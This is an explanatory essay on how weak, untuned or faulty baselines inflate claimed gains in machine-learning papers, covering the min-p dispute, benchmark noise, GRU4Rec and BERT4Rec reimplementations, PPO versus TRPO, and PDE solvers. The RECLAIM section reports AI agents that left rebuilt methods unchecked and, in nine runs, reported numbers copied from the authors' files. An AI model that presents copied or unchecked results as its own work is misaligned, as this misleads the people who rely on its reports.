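Wen and colleagues also found that good settings for one optimizer can be poor for another. Running every method with identical hyperparameters therefore favours whichever method the settings happen to suit, even though it looks fair.

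### The dispute over min-p sampling

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of one) according to the probability it assigns to each candidate. Raising the temperature makes the choice more random. To avoid nonsense, most systems first discard unlikely tokens. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token at least a given fraction as likely as the top token. If the most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%, top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the first, because the others fall below 8%, a tenth of the top token's probability.

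Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improved the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. ICLR, a leading conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, and the paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission. Part of the main table shows the percentage accuracy of the model Mistral 7B on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

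| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, top-p | 29.02 | 25.00 | 24.78 | 6.47 |
| GPQA, min-p | 29.18 | 25.89 | 28.13 | 26.34 |
| GSM8K, top-p | 36.09 | 27.67 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K, min-p | 35.18 | 30.86 | 18.42 | 6.21 |

Read column by column, min-p wins nearly everywhere and by a huge margin on the right. But a user who wants correct answers would choose the temperature as well. The best score in each row is at 0.7, and there the two rules are about level, given a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. (On GPQA, guessing would get 25%.)

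Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, made this comparison properly. They tested 18 models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, with six values each for min-p, top-p and top-k (a rule that keeps a fixed number of tokens), and three seeds per combination. For plain sampling, which discards no tokens, they could vary only the temperature. They then simulated an expected-best-score curve for each rule. For every N from 1 to 100, they drew N settings at random, recorded the best score, and averaged it over 150 repeats.

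With equal tuning budgets, min-p had no general advantage. Schaeffer (2025) reported in a blog post that the choice of sampling rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that top-p did better on the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the test had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied that format from Nguyen and colleagues' notebook. When the critics repeated the test with the standard format, the results barely changed, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models.

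The critics also found that, in a test where a language model judged creative writing, Nguyen and colleagues had originally tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. They then reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). The revised paper gives the higher top-p score.

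That paper's appendix also contains an example of a lucky run. Min-p's best win rate was 56.54% at temperature 1.5, where plain sampling scored 53.18%. With another seed and the same settings, min-p scored 52.86%, slightly below that plain sampling score.

The human ratings had a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues had set top-p to 0.1 in half of the conditions, which leaves very few tokens to sample from. At temperature 1, readers rated the diversity of stories generated with that setting 2.40 out of 10, compared with 7.04 for top-p at 0.9. Pooling all conditions therefore made top-p look much worse overall. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the other half of the conditions. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests.

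Nguyen and colleagues stand by their main claim. In the revised paper, they defend fixed temperatures because users commonly pick one, and say they took each rule's settings from common recommendations and earlier research. They added a second human study with a better setting for top-p and interpret it as confirming the first. Schaeffer and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same data because min-p led only in conditions where every rule scored worse than it could have in other conditions. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a test with 20 settings per rule, in which min-p gave a better combination of accuracy and variety.

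The two sides are partly answering different questions. The critics' test shows that min-p does not raise the best accuracy a user can reach on GSM8K. The test is much less informative for a writer who wants a high temperature for its own sake, because taking the best score over all temperatures discards the high-temperature results, where min-p helps. Output does seem to degrade more slowly with min-p as temperature rises, and the critics allow that the data weakly support some benefit there. The broader claim that min-p is also better at ordinary settings has not held up.

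The dispute over min-p has had little effect on how researchers treat the method, if its main critic is right. Schaeffer (2026) writes that a paper that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025 relied on min-p's supposed advantage, and that another ICLR oral in 2026 repeated the same evaluation mistakes.

### When a gain is smaller than the noise

Even with equal tuning, a small lead may be luck, and some popular benchmarks are very noisy. AIME 2024, a competition often used to test reasoning models, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose reference scores came up in the dispute over reinforcement learning, ran the same models on such tests with many seeds and found that the standard deviation between runs was typically 5 to 15 points.

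Suppose each model's score on a 30-problem exam has a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. With one run per model, the gap between two models has a standard error of 8.5 points, so a 5-point lead is very little evidence that one model is better. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 2.7 points. A researcher would need 32 runs per model for a true gain of 3 points to equal two standard errors. Those runs would still cover only the same 30 problems, and a different exam might favour the other model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models trained with reinforcement learning under one careful setup, many of the gains were much smaller than claimed.

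Open-ended answers bring in another source of error, because another language model usually does the grading. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 such grades, from nine judges who scored dozens of systems three times each on questions from well-known benchmarks. From these he estimated the smallest difference that a test could reliably detect:

minimum detectable difference ≈ 1.96 · √(2σ²)

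Here σ² is the error variance of one system's average score. Part of it comes from the choice of questions and shrinks as the test gets longer. Another part comes from individual judges favouring particular systems and shrinks only with more judges.

With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of questions, the smallest detectable difference (the detection threshold) ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median of 60 improvements that Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28. All 17 improvements claimed on MT-Bench, a popular set of conversation tasks, were below that benchmark's threshold. Adding questions would not have helped much, because the threshold with one judge would be at least 0.40 even with unlimited questions.

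These limits may be somewhat too strict. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, which increases the disagreement. The limits also count a judge's taste as error, so they suit the claim that a system is better but not the narrower claim that one particular judge prefers it. An improvement below the limit can still be real, even though the test cannot show it.

Asking judges to pick the better of two answers works far better than asking them to score each answer, and one judge is then enough to rank systems reliably. But judges favour whichever answer comes first, by 8.6 percentage points in Anand's data, so researchers have to show each pair in both orders. Even so, 70% of 53 published claims based on such win rates involved differences too small to detect.

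Few authors report enough for readers to check any of this. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

### Whether fair tuning is affordable

Authors who leave their baselines untuned have two reasonable defences. The first is that many people use methods with their default settings, so a comparison at defaults shows the results those people will get. The second is that thorough tuning takes a lot of computing time. Schaeffer and colleagues used about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics cards to compare four ways of choosing a language model's next word, on one benchmark. Dodge and colleagues estimated that a random search would need 18 days on a graphics card to match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model from 2017.

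The first defence works only if both methods really run at defaults. An established method has defaults chosen years ago for other data, whereas a new method's authors usually pick its defaults after seeing how it performs on the benchmarks in the table. The table then compares an untuned method with a tuned one, even if the authors call both sets of settings defaults.

A fair comparison requires equal tuning budgets, but they can be small. If researchers can run each method only ten times, they can try ten settings of each and report that number, and neither method has an expected advantage from the search. A small budget does add noise. In the example with a spread of 1 point, the gap between two equally good methods has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points when each gets five settings, and 0.6 when each gets 100. Five settings each are therefore enough to test a claimed gain of 5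 points, but not a gain of half a point.

Researchers can also make a convincing case with less compute by giving the baseline a larger tuning budget than the new method. As Dodge and colleagues point out, if the method with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more can't overturn the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, nobody can tell whether the method or the budget was responsible.

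Giving each method the same number of trials is still only roughly fair. One method may have more settings to explore than another, or take 25 times as long per run, and researchers may already know a sensible range for an old method after decades of use. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can make such comparisons entirely fair, and the eight well-chosen settings on MovieLens support that doubt. Readers can allow for these differences only if the paper gives both the number of settings tried and the ranges searched. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing, 10% gave the number and 8% gave the ranges.

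## Comparing different implementations of the same method

Tuning a baseline fairly does not help if its code does not implement the method it is named after. Researchers often rewrite an existing method because its original code is slow, missing or written for a framework they do not use, and then list the new version in their table under the old name. When other researchers compared several implementations of the same method, the scores sometimes differed by a few per cent and sometimes by more than half.

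### How a reimplementation departs from the original

Some reimplementations lack a detail that the original paper never mentioned. In reinforcement learning, for example, an attempt at a task can end because the program failed or because its time ran out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the code has to handle these endings differently, because no reward can follow a failure, whereas a program that ran out of time could have earned more. Code that treats both endings as failures trains on wrong values. The mistake isn't visible in a results table, and the researchers who made it usually don't know about it.

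Other reimplementations leave out features to save work. Readers can find this out only if the paper identifies the code it used and they compare that code with the original.

Even original code can unintentionally use a different setting from the one in the paper. *RECLAIM*, the study of AI agents reproducing papers, includes a case from TAMI, a method for predicting links in changing networks. The TAMI paper sets a parameter γ to 0.9, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it, but TAMI's training script never passes that value to the part of the model that needs it. That part uses its default of 0.5 instead, without an error message.

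Readers can spot a plain bug from the results only when its effects are odd enough. In the code for TTPL, a route-planning method, the script reads the word "False" as true, so one feature stays on whatever the user types. An agent in *RECLAIM* ran the script with the feature set to on and then to off, and got 2.8574% both times. A reader might notice two identical rows or an absurdly low score, but not a bug that lowers a baseline's score by two points.

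Differences in preprocessing are easier to spot if papers report the size of their datasets. The paper on SemCoT, a reasoning method, reports 300 problems in one test set, but the authors' file contains 200.

Finally, implementations may differ in the evaluation harness, the code that feeds a model its inputs, extracts its answers and computes the score. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (Petrov and Macdonald, 2022) tested recommender systems on data from the video-game shop Steam and measured recall@10, the share of cases in which the right item ranked in the top ten. When the harness ranked the right item against 100 others, plain matrix factorization scored 0.347 and one version of the newer BERT4Rec scored 0.233. When it ranked the whole catalogue, the order reversed, with matrix factorization scoring 0.040 and BERT4Rec 0.074. A careful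 reader can catch this difference if both papers being compared describe how they ranked the items.

### Six versions of GRU4Rec

The most thorough comparison of this kind examines GRU4Rec, a 2015 recommender that many later papers use as a baseline. Given the items a visitor has viewed in one session on a shopping site, GRU4Rec ranks the other items by how likely the visitor is to view them next. It is trained to score the item the visitor did view next above a sample of other items, called negative samples.

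*The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) compares the official code for a recommendation algorithm with six versions written by other people. The version in Microsoft Recommenders was a different algorithm with the same name. It used item categories as extra input, and it ranked items so slowly that its own example ranked only 50.

Hidasi and Czapp tested the other five versions on five datasets from online shops. They first made only the repairs needed to run each version, then fixed many of its bugs. They also ran the official code with features switched off to match each version, which shows how much of the drop in recall@20 came from missing features. The table gives the range of drops compared with the full official code, across the datasets and the training objectives that each version supports.

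| Version | Main omissions and faults | Loss as released | Loss after repairs | Loss of official code with matching features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC-pytorch | No extra negative samples; errors in both training objectives; memory of a session not cleared correctly | 63–99% | 37–72% | 29–50% |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | No extra negative samples; only one objective; a bad starting value that stops training from converging | 43–94% | 32–49% | 32–44% |
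| Recpack | Sessions grouped wrongly; different starting weights; one setting doing the work of two | 5–51% | 5–51% | 1–14% |
| KerasGRU4Rec | No negative sampling; only one objective; several settings fixed in the code | 6–36% | 1–21% | 1–14% |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | A typo that stops the code from running; a missing optimizer setting | 1–23% | No further repairs | 0–14% |

All five also lack shared embeddings, an option that uses one set of numbers to represent an item both as input and as a possible recommendation.

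The largest drops in recall are probably the least likely to mislead readers. On one dataset, GRU4REC-pytorch had a recall of 0.009 where the official code had 0.680, and anyone who had seen another GRU4Rec result would suspect a fault. Torch-GRU4Rec, the best of the five, is more likely to mislead. On the RetailRocket dataset, its recall was 0.383, compared with 0.495 for the official code. A new method with a recall of 0.42 would appear to beat GRU4Rec by 10% but would be 15% worse than the official code.

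A higher score also doesn't prove that the code is more faithful. As Hidasi and Czapp repaired Recpack, its recall with one objective on the Coveo dataset fell from 0.209 to 0.154. Speed matters too, because researchers can't tune a baseline properly if each run takes days. One pass through the largest dataset took KerasGRU4Rec 34 hours and the official code six minutes.

Some of these losses may be overstated. Hidasi and Czapp tuned only the official code, with 200 trials on each dataset, and reused its settings for the other versions, which might have done better with their own. Hidasi also led the work that introduced GRU4Rec, so he has an interest in its reputation. But the bugs are specific, and anyone can check them in the public code. It is much harder to know how many published comparisons the bugs spoiled, because most papers do not say which implementation of a baseline they used.

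### BERT4Rec and the length of training

Petrov and Macdonald began with conflicting published comparisons of two recommendation models, BERT4Rec and SASRec. BERT4Rec learns by filling in items hidden at random in a user's history, whereas the older SASRec learns to predict each item from the earlier ones. The paper that introduced BERT4Rec in 2019 reported that it beat SASRec on all four datasets tested. Across 134 comparisons in 40 peer-reviewed papers, however, BERT4Rec won 86, SASRec won 32, and 16 had mixed results. Papers disagreed even when they used the same dataset. On MovieLens-1M, a collection of a million film ratings, BERT4Rec won 13 of 18 comparisons.

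To find out why, Petrov and Macdonald ran three public implementations of BERT4Rec and one they wrote themselves, each with its default settings. These are the results on MovieLens-1M, where each implementation ranked the correct film against 100 others.

| Model and code | Recall@10 | Difference from published BERT4Rec score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec, as published | 0.697 | – |
| BERT4Rec, original code | 0.522 | −25% |
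| BERT4Rec, RecBole library | 0.456 | −35% |
| BERT4Rec, BERT4Rec-VAE project | 0.670 | −4% |
| BERT4Rec, Petrov and Macdonald's code | 0.687 | −2% |
| SASRec | 0.637 | −9% |

When run with its original code, BERT4Rec scored below the model it was supposed to outperform, mainly because the default settings stopped training too early. Training with those settings took about 42 minutes, but the original code needed almost 11 hours to come within 5% of the published recall and 21 hours to come within 5% on a second measure. The original paper did not give the training time, so researchers who ran the original code in good faith would have reported a poor baseline.

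The effect on later claims could be large. In the paper on DuoRec, a newer recommender, BERT4Rec has a recall of 0.132 on MovieLens-1M when ranking all films, and DuoRec has 0.294, more than twice as much. Petrov and Macdonald's version of BERT4Rec reached 0.282, which would cut DuoRec's lead to 4%, although the two papers' setups may differ in other ways. Training length is a likely explanation for the conflicting results, but Petrov and Macdonald did not rerun the 40 papers' experiments, and they tested training time systematically only for the original code on MovieLens-1M.

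### Earlier evidence from reinforcement learning

Researchers had already found similar problems in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) tested three public implementations of TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change a program's behaviour, using the same settings and five random seeds for each. On HalfCheetah, a task in which the program learns to make a simulated animal run, the original code scored 1,939 on average, rllab's version 834, and OpenAI's 205. On another task, Hopper, OpenAI's version scored slightly higher than the original.

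The inventors of PPO, a newer algorithm, had used OpenAI's version of TRPO. In the same tests, PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah, more than ten times as much as OpenAI's TRPO. It beat the original TRPO code by only 262 points, less than the standard error of about 350.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the algorithm itself. PPO's standard code contained nine additions that the PPO paper described as minor details or left out, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The TRPO baselines lacked them. The study tested both algorithms with and without such additions, averaging each result over at least 80 trained agents.

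| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Standard PPO, which includes the additions, beats plain TRPO, which doesn't, by 501 points on Walker2d and 470 on Hopper, but a reader would have seen only the two algorithms' names. When both have additions, PPO's leads shrink to 242 and 47, and TRPO wins on Humanoid. The Humanoid comparison is not entirely fair to PPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO, including one made specially for it, but gave PPO its standard set. The Hopper result is still strong evidence that the additions, rather than PPO's new update rule, produced most of the gain there.

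### One metric, several scripts

Two papers can also implement the method identically but compute the score differently. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) compared common ways of computing the translation metric BLEU and found differences of up to 1.8 points. Most of the variation came from how researchers split the human reference translations into tokens and cleaned them up. Post released a tool, SacreBLEU, that processes the reference translations itself and prints a signature describing its settings. Scores with the same signature are comparable. Marie and colleagues (2021) found that researchers often left the signature out or compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other scripts.

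For language models, the harness usually writes the prompt and scores the answer, so it can change the result much more, as the 19-point spread across Shao and colleagues' five prompts showed. The scoring is easy to check, because two scripts can score the same saved outputs. In *RECLAIM*, an agent evaluating an object-detection model ran out of memory with the authors' scorer and wrote a version that did the scoring in smaller pieces. Before using it on the full test set, the agent ran both scorers on 3,000 images and got identical precision values.

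### How often AI agents rebuild a method correctly

*RECLAIM* measures how hard it is to reproduce a method with and without its authors' code. Four AI agents each made one attempt to reproduce a chosen result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, within a set tolerance and computing budget. For 34 papers, the agents had the released code, data and trained models. For 33, they had to train the model themselves, and for the other 33 there was no code, so they had to write the method from the paper. A separate language model graded the logs and outputs, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

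The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41% of those that released everything, 27% of those that needed training, and 15% of those without code. Across all four agents, the rates were 23%, 22% and 10%. Another language model sorted the 400 runs by their main outcome.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
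| Wrote some or all of the method and never checked it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran a different experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or data split | 38 |
| Stopped before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not get the software to install or work together | 24 |
| Never started the experiment | 13 |
| Reported a number found in the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

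More computing time would probably not have helped much, since failed runs used only 29% of their budget on average. The researchers left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so the best current agents may well do better. They also had no human reproductions to compare with. Some of the 76 near misses could be due to chance, different hardware or errors in the papers.

The unchecked reimplementations are the most relevant to baseline tables, because a human researcher can make the same mistake. One example is the agent that scored 54.21% with its copy of a baseline, where the paper reported 61.4%. The paper labels this baseline CE, presumably for cross-entropy, the standard objective for training a classifier. If so, the baseline contains none of the paper's new ideas, and the 7.2-point shortfall suggests a fault in the parts that both methods share, such as the data, the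 network or the training schedule. The agent had both numbers and could have looked for the fault. Instead it built the new method on those same parts, so its result of 40.82%, against the paper's 65.9%, is almost no evidence of how well the new method works.

If a new paper had used the faulty copy as its baseline, a method that scored 58% would have appeared to beat the baseline by 3.8 points, even though the published version scored 3.4 points higher than the new method. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before spending computing time on it.

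### Matching the published score first

These cases suggest that, at a minimum, a reimplementation should match the original's published score on the original data, with the original evaluation procedure, before researchers use it on new data. Henderson and colleagues had already recommended that new implementations of baselines match the results of the original code. The agent's copy fails this test because its score is 12% too low, and the RecBole version of BERT4Rec fails it too. In the invented leaf-photograph example, the test would have meant running Birch's reimplementation of Alder on Alder's own data split and checking whether it scored about 81.9.

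Petrov and Macdonald accepted reimplementations that scored within 5% of the published result, partly because earlier research had found standard deviations of up to 2.65% between seeds. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.7%, so a perfect reimplementation would fail about 18% of the time. If scores vary less, 5% is too lenient. A reimplementation that scores 4% too low would pass, and a new method could beat it by 3% and still be worse than the original. Researchers who want to claim a small gain therefore need a closer match, averaged over several seeds.

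Testing on a single dataset can also miss differences between implementations. With either training objective, Torch-GRU4Rec's recall was within 2% of the official implementation's on the Yoochoose dataset. On RetailRocket, where the missing features mattered more, its recall was 19% or 23% lower, depending on the objective.

Matching the published score can also preserve a weak baseline if the original was badly tuned, as on MovieLens 10M. *RECLAIM* contains a possible case. A paper on LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how language models are built, reports that it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.73 to 25.76. An agent fixed a bug that had disabled the change in the released code, then trained both versions. Perplexity was 25.07 without the change and 24.93 with it, so the gain fell from 0.97 to 0.14. The grader counted this as a successful reproduction because the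 target was the new method's score. The smaller gain is uncertain because each version was trained only once, but a baseline that matched the published 26.73 would have been much weaker than the agent's.

Comparing an implementation's result with the published number doesn't work as a test when nobody can reproduce that number. For Beauty, a dataset of cosmetics reviews, the BERT4Rec paper reports a recall of 0.3025. Petrov and Macdonald tried the original code with settings meant for that dataset, up to 16 times as much training, and the original evaluation code. Nothing did significantly better than the BERT4Rec-VAE version's 0.2339, which is 23% below the published number. The published number may be wrong, or it may depend on an unrecorded detail. A researcher who required a match would have had no BERT4Rec baseline for Beauty.

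## Testing whether the right competitors were in the table

A table can omit the strongest competitor even when every method in it is well tuned and faithfully implemented. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a small graphics-card program to make it run faster. The best version was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the sensible version that the search had started from. Both figures are accurate, but the larger one includes the roughly fivefold speed difference between the naive draft and the sensible version, which doesn't measure how good the search was. Discovering that the larger figure is misleading requires knowing of a better competitor, or building one, and then running it.

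### Machine learning for the equations of physics

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as a fluid's speed and pressure change over space and time. Standard solvers approximate the solution on a grid. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it faster, usually with a standard solver as the baseline. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) proposed two rules for making this comparison fair.

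McGreivy and Hakim's first rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often use a very accurate solver to generate training data, then time their less accurate network against it. But the solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. On a two-dimensional problem, a grid half as fine in each direction has a quarter as many cells and often allows time steps twice as long, so the solver needs about an eighth of the time. Without this rule, they point out, a solver run at low accuracy could appear orders of magnitude faster than the same solver run at high accuracy.

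The second rule is to choose a solver that is efficient for the given equation. Some solvers are orders of magnitude faster than others on the same problem, and even specialists find it hard to predict which will be fastest.

McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers whose authors claimed to beat a standard solver on an equation related to fluids. Of these, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

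They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard solver outperformed the neural network. These are four of the ten:

| Problem | Network's published speed relative to the solver | Speed relative to a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| One-dimensional advection (transport by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
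| One-dimensional Burgers' equation | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The first row is from the most cited of the 76 papers. The original comparison used a solver on a 64 × 64 grid, while McGreivy and Hakim used a different type of solver on a 7 × 7 grid. The network still outperformed this solver, but by a much smaller margin.

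McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The 79% is a better guide, although it depends on their judgement of which solvers are efficient. When they were unsure, they let the paper pass. McGreivy didn't start out as a sceptic. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, he describes moving into this research as a doctoral student and finding that the methods performed much worse than advertised.

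A missing comparison can be a warning. McGreivy and Hakim also drew a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be much slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. Only seven reported the network's speed relative to a standard solver. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a win did so in the abstract. Part of this difference comes from how the papers were selected, because only papers with a speed comparison could be among the 76. But seven out of 60 is still low for a method meant to solve equations that other programs already solve.

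### Search improvements that did not add up

Text search researchers have worried about missing competitors for longer. They test their systems on shared collections of documents and queries, and many of these collections come from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations. The usual score is average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results.

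In *Improvements that don't add up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues collected published scores from 1998 to 2008. Dozens of experiments had reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, yet there was little evidence that ordinary document search had improved. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), a shorter paper on the same survey of 108 papers, reports that the free search system Terrier scored 0.248 on one collection, which beat all but four of the results published after Terrier's release in 2005. Scores did rise on a different task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so the survey could detect progress where there was some.

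Researchers can report many real improvements over a weak system without improving on a strong one. Suppose one researcher adds related words to each search query, another gives more weight to rare words, and each raises a basic system's score from 0.22 to 0.25. If both methods mostly find the same documents that the basic system missed, using them together may also give about 0.25. A mature system may already find those documents, in which case neither method would improve it.

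Nearly ten years later, when neural networks had become fashionable in search, Lin's *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018) argued that the problem had not gone away. Lin took two new papers on neural search and tested an older technique, RM3, on the same collection, Robust04. RM3 runs a search, adds characteristic words from the top documents to the query, and searches again. In the first paper, the best neural model had an average precision of 0.2971, and a well-tuned RM3 scored 0.2973. In the second, the best neural model scored 0.272 and RM3 about 0.299. The second paper had compared its models only with simpler systems, which it described as very strong.

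Lin had picked the two papers to make a point and did not claim that they were typical. Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2019) therefore collected the results of 109 papers that had used Robust04 since 2005, in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. They found no clear upward trend, and the best score, 0.3686, dated from 2009. In a third of the papers, the baseline scored below the median system in the 2004 evaluation for which TREC had created the collection. In 60%, even the best result was below RM3 with default settings. Some of those papers had other aims, such as faster search, so not every low score is a failure.

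Yang and colleagues also tested whether neural models could improve a strong system by using five of them to reorder the results of a well-tuned RM3. Only DRMM helped significantly, raising the score from 0.303 to 0.315. In its original paper, DRMM had raised a weaker baseline from 0.255 to 0.279, about twice the gain. The implementations of the other four may have held them back, because they came from a shared library and not from the models' inventors.

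### Neural recommenders against older methods

Recommender systems research had a similar episode. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues searched the proceedings of six conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 26 relevant papers that proposed neural recommenders. They could get working code and data for only 12. They tested these 12 with the original datasets and metrics, but added a fixed set of older competitors.

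Some of the added methods were very simple. One recommends the most popular items to everybody, and nearest-neighbour methods recommend what similar users liked or items similar to those a user already has. The researchers tried 50 settings for each older method that needed tuning. For all but one of the neural methods, they used the settings its inventors had reported as best.

Simple methods such as nearest neighbours outperformed eight of the 12 neural recommenders. When the researchers added established linear models and matrix factorization, only one neural recommender was still clearly ahead, and only on one dataset. An earlier version of the study covered seven neural methods and reached a similar conclusion about six of them.

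The test was demanding because the new method had to beat the best of up to 13 competitors, one of which might have come out ahead by luck. But a paper that claims to beat the state of the art is claiming to beat the best competitor. Authors may leave out strong competitors because they don't know about them. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues describe two of the added methods, which take short random walks between users and items, as simple, effective and published at leading venues, yet almost unknown in the field.

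### Baselines built by a language model

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could choose baselines from a long list of known methods. But in many sciences, someone would have to build a suitable baseline for each new problem, which few reviewers have time to do. Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could build these baselines instead.

Ellington and colleagues assembled 36 prediction tasks from papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper proposed a deep-learning method, for example to predict how well a substance dissolves or how strongly a drug binds to a protein. For each task, they gave Claude Opus 5 the training data, the test inputs without their answers, and a description of the problem. It wrote one script to train a model and make predictions. The script could run for up to 30 minutes on four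 ordinary processor cores, without pretrained models or internet access. They repeated this five times for each task.

They measured each result by its simple baseline strength:

strength = (M_auto − M_trivial) / (M_DL − M_trivial)

Here M_auto is the score of the automatically built baseline, M_DL is the published score of the deep-learning method, and M_trivial is the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average answer. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 means it matches the published method.

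One task is to predict the strength of composite materials. The trivial predictor has an error of 666.74 and the deep-learning method 212. An automatic baseline with an error of 235 (an invented figure) would have a baseline strength of (235 − 666.74) / (212 − 666.74) = 431.74 / 454.74 ≈ 0.95. The formula works for errors as well as accuracies because the numerator and denominator change sign together.

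The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the automatic baseline's median result matched or beat the published deep-learning method.

A baseline with a strength of 95.5% can still be much less accurate than the deep-learning method. In the composite example, the baseline's error is 11% larger than the deep-learning method's. On another task, predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's error is 11.206 and the deep-learning method's is 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 95.5% would have nearly three times the deep-learning method's error on that task. The 12 matches are therefore more informative than the median.

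One concern about those matches is that the model could often read the score it was supposed to reach. The task descriptions gave the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, and the model read the description in every attempt. But it never had the test answers, and none of its scripts used the published score. Ellington and colleagues also ran nine tasks without these descriptions, hiding any published scores that appeared word for word in the papers. The median strength was 0.88 when the model had the full paper and 0.82 when it had no text from it.

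Four of those nine tasks were also among the 36, and on three the results matched the earlier ones. On the fourth, predicting finger forces from nerve and muscle signals, the strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15. The missing description had advised building a separate model for each person and direction of movement. So the descriptions sometimes helped a great deal, but probably more through advice like this than through the published scores. Ellington and colleagues could not rule out that some of the papers or datasets were in the model's training data.

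The comparison with the published scores is also inexact. Where the original data or code had changed, the researchers could only reconstruct the task approximately. For 13 tasks, they compared a result on one split of the data with a published figure from a study that had used several splits. They did not rerun the deep-learning methods, so every M_DL is in effect a copied number and carries the usual risk that the conditions differed.

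Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, nearly always because of a bug in the script. The headline figures exclude these attempts. Counting each as a strength of zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but does not change the median.

The baselines were also not always simple. The instructions asked for a "reasonable" model and allowed neural networks. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. A match therefore shows that someone could have reached the published accuracy quickly and with few resources, though not necessarily with a simple model. It doesn't show that the original paper left out simple baselines, or that its method has no other merits, such as explaining a biological process.

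Despite these limits, the procedure is a useful screen, because half an hour of computing can produce a competitor that nobody had thought to run. But only a strong automatic baseline is informative, because a weak one may just mean that the language model did a poor job. All six tasks with a median strength below 0.5 had at least one failed attempt.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

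In AI safety research, comparisons with stronger competitors have changed opinions of sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying what happens inside language models. For each word or part of a word, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, corresponds to a concept people can recognise, so that they could detect the concept by checking whether its feature is active, or steer the model by strengthening that feature.

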